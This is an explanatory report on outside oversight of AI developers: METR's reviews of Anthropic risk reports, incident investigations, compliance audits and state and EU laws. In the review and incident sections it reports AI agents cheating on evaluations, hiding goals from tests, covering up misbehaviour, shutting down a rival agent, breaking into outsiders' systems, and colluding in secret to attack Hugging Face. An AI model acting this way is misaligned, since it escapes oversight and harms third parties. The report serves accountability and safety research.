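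Cotra argues for publishing evidence, which is hardest to do in these conditions because a company that fears disclosure can decline to take part. Six weeks after her essay, her employer published its most detailed study of a developer so far, without most of the best evidence.

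## Reviewing a developer's risk report and investigating its incidents

A risk report is a developer's written case that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Reviewing one requires much less access than assessing a whole company, because the developer has already gathered the evidence and built an argument on it, and the reviewer has to decide whether that argument holds. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic. METR has also begun to investigate incidents in which agents have already done something their developer never intended.

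### How a review works

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. They used "sabotage" to mean an AI system acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties it might take on under its own safety policy, and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

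METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to copy. On 20 August 2025, a small METR team received the unredacted draft and Anthropic's proposed redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic also let the team ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

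METR restated Anthropic's argument before judging it. Anthropic had considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as an AI system poisoning the training data of future models, and made three claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Restating an argument this way makes its gaps easier to see. METR complained that Anthropic had not said which evidence was critical, so readers could not tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

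For each claim in Anthropic's risk report, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. Because these judgements were separate, a reviewer could agree with a claim but find its reasoning unsound. METR called a problem minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if it added real uncertainty, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion.

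One of METR's most useful findings came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first stated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic may well have believed its first statement until it checked.

METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is little evidence, but the method is worth copying because it can reveal differences between what a company believes about itself and what its staff see.

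A reviewer who has read the full text can also tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR asked how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any redacted passage was material to METR's disagreements. METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had justified four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and thought Anthropic could publish part of another redacted passage with little downside.

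The developer usually revises its report in response to the review, and the reviewer then updates the review. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the published version listed 9 and 3. These revisions improve the report but hide how weak the first draft was. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one that accounts for the developer's changes. METR recommends the first to readers.

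### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field was very low. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because that was the field it understood best. It then argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

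That last claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found several faults in the survey.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand, so even sixteen honest answers cannot show that the risk is very low.

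Five of the sixteen had first given a more worrying answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

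Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, although the person's original answer had been one of the worrying ones, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

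One missing answer out of sixteen hardly changes the evidence, but "none of the participants" is a much stronger claim than the survey supported. METR learned of the missing answer only through private correspondence, so an outsider who had only the published report could not have found the mistake. METR rated it a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

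The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in its title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. A label on the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor problems. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, as it had found in its own experiments with programmers. People may be even worse at estimating the upper limit of what a model can do when they have barely used it.

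Better answers would still have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because AI can speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers. For example, progress could become much faster if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic that autumn supported this objection, since people were still directing the research.

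METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but said it lacked the expertise to assess fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

Despite these faults, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

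Opus 4.6 turned out to be safe in this respect, but METR's agreement does not mean that Anthropic had good grounds for releasing it. At the time of release, the months of public use had not happened yet, and the company's case rested mainly on a survey that could not support it.

A model that only the developer's employees use also produces no evidence from public use. By the time METR published, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

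METR recommended that Anthropic add an option such as "less than 1%" to the survey or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more staff, using neutral wording, and stating how much access each person had had to the model. Anthropic could also track measures that might give earlier warning, including how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research.

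### How the reviews changed

In both of its reviews of sabotage risk, METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it was much less satisfied with the evidence the second time.

| | Sabotage, October 2025 | Sabotage, March 2026 | Automated R&D, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Time from start to publication | About 10 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 9 weeks |
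| Main objection | The model might hide bad goals without reasoning about them in writing | Weak evidence about both alignment and the limits of ability | The survey could not support the conclusion |
| Effect of revisions | From 23 problems to 12 | 8 problems removed | 2 problems removed |
| Developer's right to veto publication | None reported | Yes, not used | Yes, not used |

In October 2025, METR thought Opus 4 could in theory have hidden its goals from Anthropic's tests. During training, it might have learned to recognise tests and conceal its goals without elaborate reasoning. METR still considered the risk low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

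That reassurance was harder to give for Opus 4.6. In March, METR objected that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, and again criticised the survey of 16 employees. It expected the model to recognise artificial tests, and was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not have hidden bad goals from them. METR had found some misconduct that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although its infrastructure and detection methods differed between the two models.

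In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, had methodological faults and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly full coverage, and have people attack its review systems to find weaknesses. Two weeks later, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer working only from a written report would probably not have found them.

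The right to veto is more worrying than the power to redact, because a company could use it to suppress a review it disliked. METR had one protection against this. Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions, but Anthropic still had a veto over METR's review of 20 October 2026.

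That review covered part of Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August. According to ITmedia's Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic used internally. In one experiment where several agents competed in the same workspace, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

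METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Its 20 October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, and its 5 November review covered automated R&D. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR's response as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low.

In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's view of what the model could do but criticised the evidence for it. In its November review, METR also questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early-warning threshold. By then METR had its own study of acceleration, so it could rely less on evidence selected by Anthropic.

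The five reviews share a weakness, since a developer that chooses its reviewer could choose a lenient one. METR has not yet published a review that rejects Anthropic's overall conclusion. That may be because the risks were low, and METR's criticisms are detailed enough to show that it did not just approve what it received. But nobody knows what would happen if a reviewer concluded that the risk was high while Anthropic held a veto. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. A review commissioned by the trust would at least depend less on the managers whose report was being reviewed.

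### What an incident inquiry has to establish

Risk reports mostly cover harm that has not happened. After an incident, investigators can study a real failure, but they must work out how much it reveals about the model. On 28 July 2026, METR published a framework for outside investigations of agents that take sophisticated actions against human intent. It sets out the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings.

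An incident investigation has to reconstruct what the agents did, rerun the models to see what changes their behaviour, look for causes in their training, and judge whether the developer's remedy will work. Anthropic's own investigation of four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, shows some of the difficulties.

Reconstructing an incident starts with finding all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had investigated that incident.

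Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This result depends on both filters working, and in the second, Claude judged the conduct of Claude models. In its March review, METR had recommended using several different models for important checks, so that one model's blind spots or collusion would matter less.

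The agents may also have altered the evidence. In October 2026 METR argued that tools for observing AI systems should be treated as security-critical infrastructure, because agents were starting to cover up misbehaviour. An investigator needs logs that the agents could not change and an account of how the developer protected those logs.

Rerunning the model can show whether an incident was a one-off and help investigators understand how the model interpreted its situation, though its answers need careful interpretation. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a stranger's computer during a hacking exercise, used a password it found to gain administrator access, and viewed one person's private information. When Anthropic later questioned the model, 79% of its answers described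 the target as built for the exercise, and 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. None said that the target probably belonged to an unrelated third party.

Those answers fit the original run, in which the model considered that possibility in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning. But they do not show that it would have stopped if it had known the truth, and in the UK AI Security Institute's reruns, Mythos 5 usually did not stop. An inquiry should therefore question the model and also change the facts to see what it does.

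Finding causes in training is harder because investigators need to know what the developer rewarded. Anthropic identified two recurring problems, which CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes as biased reasoning about whether the internet was real and recklessness in pursuit of a task. These descriptions don't explain what caused the behaviour. In its 2025 review of Opus 4, METR had warned of a possible cause, that training might have rewarded the model for ignoring instructions when it could cheat and for concealing this. To test such a hypothesis, an investigator would have to examine the training tasks and see whether models trained differently behave better.

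How investigators judge the remedy depends on which cause they accept. Correcting the configuration error that gave Claude internet access would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have made Claude more careful the next time someone made such a mistake. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from that letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

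The January incident suggests that letting the model quit could be another remedy. The model had accidentally broken its assigned target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit eight times before it attacked anything else, but the test had no working exit. Adding one might have prevented the attack, and this would be easy to test by rerunning the exercise.

### The attack on Hugging Face

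METR also helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a hacking evaluation. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for Redwood Research, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and METR published the report on 26 August, so the investigation and writing took at most 37 days. CNA reports that METR's account was 91 pages long and that Redwood also investigated separately.

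METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days, and they often tried to hide what they were doing. METR thought the agents were trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked more than to steal the answers.

If METR is right about the motive, the agents were cheating in a very elaborate way and were not trying to gain lasting power. That is somewhat reassuring about their aims but much less so about their capabilities, because a group of agents could coordinate in the same way for a worse purpose. A propensity test that examines one agent at a time would miss this kind of collaboration.

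Around 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack. Comparing them with the agents that did would be a good way to look for causes. They may have received different messages, worked on different tasks, or refused. Investigators could test these explanations by rerunning agents with different versions of the message board, if OpenAI gave them the necessary models and computing power.

METR had access to only some of OpenAI's data. The title of its report mentions the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration but not their training or OpenAI's response, which a full inquiry would also cover. With limited access and just over five weeks, the investigators were better placed to establish what the agents did than why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into root causes.

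There are good reasons to question the inquiry's independence. METR's *Featured Research* lists it as a partnership, and OpenAI controlled the investigators' access to internal evidence. METR also depended on OpenAI for tokens and future access, as it usually does. It had assessed the risk from OpenAI's internal agents that spring and evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol only weeks before the attack. An investigator that has already judged the same developer's systems may be reluctant to find that its earlier assessment missed something important.

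The report's title nevertheless calls the investigation independent, and METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. METR also describes the investigation as brief, which discourages readers from treating it as conclusive. Redwood's separate investigation provides some check on METR's account, and CNA attributes the finding about the coordinated swarm to both. But the two organisations often work together, and a Redwood contractor helped write METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams.

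METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September. This gave legislators an account of the attack from people who had examined some of OpenAI's evidence, which is clearly better than relying on the company alone. It also makes the gaps in that evidence matter more, because an incomplete explanation could influence policy.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

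When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September 2026, it also announced that it had engaged METR to investigate all four. The published terms give METR broader access than it had at OpenAI. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This should help investigators tell whether the attacks were isolated or part of a pattern that Anthropic's searches missed.

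According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. If the work began on the day of the announcement, the first period ended on 4 November. It is unclear whether they extended it. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no findings from the inquiry, but it also omits the published Hugging Face investigation, so METR may have published findings that it did not list.

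METR worked on several other projects at Anthropic during those eight weeks, including the acceleration study and the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Knowledge from one project can help with another, but it also means that one small organisation does much of the outside scrutiny of Anthropic. If METR misunderstands something basic about the company, the same mistake could affect several assessments.

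Anthropic's legal interests may also conflict with openness. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim would oblige prosecutors to investigate. A company worried about prosecution has a reason to be careful about what it lets outsiders publish, even if it wants to know why its model misbehaved.

Voluntary inquiries also cover only the incidents that a developer acknowledges. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident until Reuters made it public.

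## Compliance audits and the laws that require them

An inquiry like METR's at Anthropic happens only if the developer agrees to it. A law can force a developer to let an outsider in, but it has to specify what the outsider should check. Illinois, the first US state to require AI developers to let an outsider in, chose to have the outsider check compliance with written requirements. A duty to follow a published policy is probably easier to enforce than a duty to answer an open question about risk.

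### How an auditor does the work

The developer from the start of this report promised to test every new model for the ability to copy itself. Suppose its policy also promises that staff will review every serious alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours, and the developer hires an auditor to check whether it kept both promises over the past year.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, which is the parts of the company, the models and the period that the audit covers. A badly chosen scope can make an honest audit misleading. For example, if an audit covers only models sold to the public, the auditor won't examine the AI agents used inside the company, and readers of the conclusion may not realise this.

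Compliance audits also need criteria precise enough to compare with evidence. An auditor can check the promise to review serious alerts only if someone has defined "serious" and "review". If opening an alert for four seconds counts as a review, the developer could pass even if nobody had thought about any of the alerts. The auditor should settle these definitions before seeing the records, because afterwards both sides will know which definitions would let the developer pass.

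She then collects every version of the policy in force during the year, the list of models, the test records and the log of alerts. She has to check that the lists are complete, because a model missing from the list of models will never appear in her sample. She can, for example, compare that list with the company's computing bills.

The auditor interviews staff to find out whether they follow the procedure. A manager may describe the policy as written, while the engineer on duty explains that nobody looks at alerts on Sundays. It therefore helps to interview them separately and to ask the engineer to trace one real alert from beginning to end.

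The developer released only four models, so the auditor can check the test records for all of them. But the monitoring system raised 3,000 serious alerts during the year, so she draws 60 of them at random. If staff reviewed all 60 in time, she can be 95% confident that they were late for fewer than about 5% of the year's alerts. With a sample of 25 and no late reviews, that limit would be about 11%. If she finds three late reviews among the 60, her best estimate is 5%, or 150 alerts over the year, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12.5%.

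Drawing the sample from the whole year tests whether the procedure operated all year. A company that started reviewing alerts in November could look excellent to an auditor who checks only one week in December. In security auditing, a SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of an organisation's controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. METR's certification was Type I when an attacker stole its API key.

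Next, the auditor classifies each departure from the criteria as major or minor. If one of the four models has no test record, that is probably a major non-conformity, since the developer promised in its policy to test them all. The three late reviews might be minor if each was an hour late in a busy week, but major if all three fell on Sundays and show that nobody was on duty. Before the auditor decides, the developer should have a chance to produce missing records or correct mistakes, but not to negotiate the classification.

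The auditor's opinion depends on how serious and widespread the departures are. Accountants use four kinds of opinion, which AI auditors can borrow. An unqualified opinion means the organisation complied in all important respects. A qualified opinion means it complied except for a stated problem, such as the untested model. An adverse opinion means the failures are so extensive that the organisation did not comply overall. If the developer refuses to hand over its logs, the auditor may have to issue a disclaimer, which means she could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. A disclaimer should worry a reader almost as much as a finding of failure would.

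Finally, the developer finds and corrects the cause of each failure, and the auditor returns to check. If the remedy was a weekend rota, she needs a new sample of weekend alerts from the months after it began, because a written rota doesn't prove that anyone followed it.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor who checks only a sample can be wrong, so professional standards set out how much work is needed to support a conclusion. The main international standard for subjects other than historical financial accounts is ISAE 3000, which distinguishes two levels of assurance.

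Reasonable assurance is a higher level of assurance than limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and she states positively that, in her opinion, the company complied. For limited assurance, she does considerably less work, often mainly interviews and a check of whether the overall figures look plausible, and she states only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the company had not complied. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage.

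In the example, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the alert policy, talk to the team and look at monthly totals. She would probably miss the late Sundays unless a total looked odd. A company could truthfully describe either piece of work as "independent assurance", so anyone relying on it should check the level of assurance and the wording of the conclusion.

Reasonable assurance also needs suitable criteria. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a developer ran its self-copying test before each release, but cannot currently do so for the claim that the developer's models would stay under control, because there is no agreement on what evidence would be enough to show that.

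### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, whether a frontier developer or a bank with a chatbot. It covers the organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which it handles AI.

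The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and how its systems could affect people, audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including ones on data quality and the reporting of concerns. The organisation states in writing which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the others.

Certification usually takes two visits. On the first, auditors from a certification body read the documents and decide whether the organisation is ready. On the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. The organisation has to correct any major non-conformity before it gets a certificate, but for a minor one it only needs an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

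A certificate therefore means that, within the stated scope, the organisation's management system met the standard when the auditors sampled it. It does not mean that any particular model is safe, or that the auditors tested any models. The standard requires an organisation to assess risks against criteria that the organisation sets, and it places no limit on an agent's capabilities. A developer with lenient risk criteria could satisfy the standard by applying them consistently.

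Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American assessment firm, had certified it under the standard. The four incidents in which Claude models later broke into outsiders' systems don't show that Schellman made a mistake, because certification doesn't guarantee that a company will never misconfigure a test. The standard does require Anthropic to find and correct the cause, so an auditor could reasonably ask at the next annual visit whether it had done so. But a customer would have been wrong to treat the certificate as evidence that Claude would not break into outsiders' systems.

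The certificate is still useful for more ordinary purposes. A company with nobody responsible for AI risk and no records of its decisions is unlikely to get one, so a buyer can screen for such problems without sending in its own auditors.

### New York City's experience with hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent bias audit every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates.

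The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires the audit but sets no minimum ratio, so the audit produces a measurement rather than a finding of conformity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sued for discrimination.

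For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

Some of the other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters have the final say, and it need not tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

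For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers worked out among themselves what it meant in practice. These interviews can't show how common a problem is, but they help explain why the students found so few reports.

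Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined enforcement by the city's consumer protection department, which relied mainly on complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. Even a successful complaint might not have mattered much to a large employer, since the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day counts as a separate violation.

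An employer in this position had little to gain from an audit, because publishing a bad ratio might invite a lawsuit, while employers that published nothing rarely faced consequences. The auditors' methods hardly mattered if most employers never hired an auditor. A law on frontier developers can avoid some of this by stating clearly who must be audited and letting outsiders see who has not been.

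### What the rules for frontier developers require

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. Of these, only the Illinois law will require frontier developers to have a compliance audit, and that requirement begins in 2028.

| Rule | Type of check | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical evaluation, usually with outsiders for companies that sign the code | Developer | "Adequate" access, information and time | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Developer must take it into account; the European Commission can order changes or impose fines |
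| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | Summary and redacted report | State can sue over violations |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | No auditor required | None | Safety framework and reports on new models | State can sue if the developer breaks its own framework |
| California SB 813 | None required; voluntary state designation for assessors | Developer, if it wants one | None | State's criteria for assessors | No consequence set for the developer |
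| California AB 1405 | None required; rules for auditors from 2029 | Client being audited | None | Details of registered auditors | Client gets suggested remedies |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure only | No auditor required | None | Safety framework and reports on new models | State can sue over violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary outside check of internal controls | Company | None | Nothing required | Board committee oversees the remedy |

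In every row where an outsider does the work, the developer selects and pays that outsider. The European Commission can appoint experts for its own investigations, and they are the only evaluators in these rules whom a public authority would choose.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act itself allows providers to do all of this in-house.

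The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, calls for outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company can follow the code to show that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluation.

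Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, including loss of control. They can forgo outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

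Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since evaluators are scarce and repeating a full evaluation for a slightly smaller model would waste their time. But the developer decides whether the first applies, partly from its own quick benchmark scores. A model that was better than its predecessor at hiding its abilities could look similarly safe on those benchmarks, and the developer could then skip the outside test most likely to find the difference. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and few organisations have both for loss of control. A developer could also offer terms that a good evaluator would refuse, then report that it had found no qualified evaluator.

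A signatory to the code has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there were none. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers in the table, but under the code, developers normally choose their own evaluators.

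### Illinois

Illinois comes closest to requiring the audit in the example above. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. From 1 January 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with these duties.

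The auditor has to describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. The developer may pay the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract between them would count.

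The state and the developer each set part of the audit criteria. The state lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and risks from models used inside the company, and the developer decides what to promise on each. One of the ten is how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so if a developer promises outside evaluations, the auditor will check that they took place. A developer that promises very little will have an easier audit. A developer could also weaken its framework after a bad audit, although it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

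The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can insist that she read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act doesn't expressly entitle her to interview staff or run a model herself. A developer could argue that documents are enough, and an auditor who accepted that would have no way to learn what staff know but haven't written down.

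Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by state officials from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to receive some.

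A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor can recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or for not having an audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

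Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. That law is stricter about follow-up. A platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and must justify rejecting any of them. Illinois could add a similar duty without changing how auditors work.

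Illinois has avoided the worst problem with New York City's law, which is that employers can argue they aren't covered because their recruiters have the final say. The Illinois law covers a company if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and its corporate group had over $500 million in revenue the year before, which leaves little room for a similar argument. From January 2027, covered companies must also file a statement with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone will be able to compare that list with the audit reports on the companies' websites.

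The first audits may have little to cover, because the enacted text of the Act gives the same 2028 starting date for audits and for the duty to have a framework. Summaries of the Act, including DLA Piper's, give that date for audits only. An auditor hired in January 2028 would have no earlier period of compliance with Illinois law to examine, though most of these companies already have frameworks because California requires them.

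The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written such standards for frontier AI safety, and the Act does not mention levels of assurance. One auditor might sample a year of monitoring alerts while another mainly reads policies and interviews managers, and both could report substantial compliance. Until a professional body or the state settles this, readers will have to compare the methods sections of the audit reports.

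### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both resemble the Illinois law but don't require an audit. Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that SB 53 makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. A large developer must follow its framework. For each new model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by disclosing that there were none.

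The California and New York laws cover nearly the same companies as the Illinois one. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law also applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing. All three states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, according to DLA Piper, and New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for repeated ones. But California and New York have to discover broken promises without an auditor's report, most likely through a whistleblower, a journalist or an incident.

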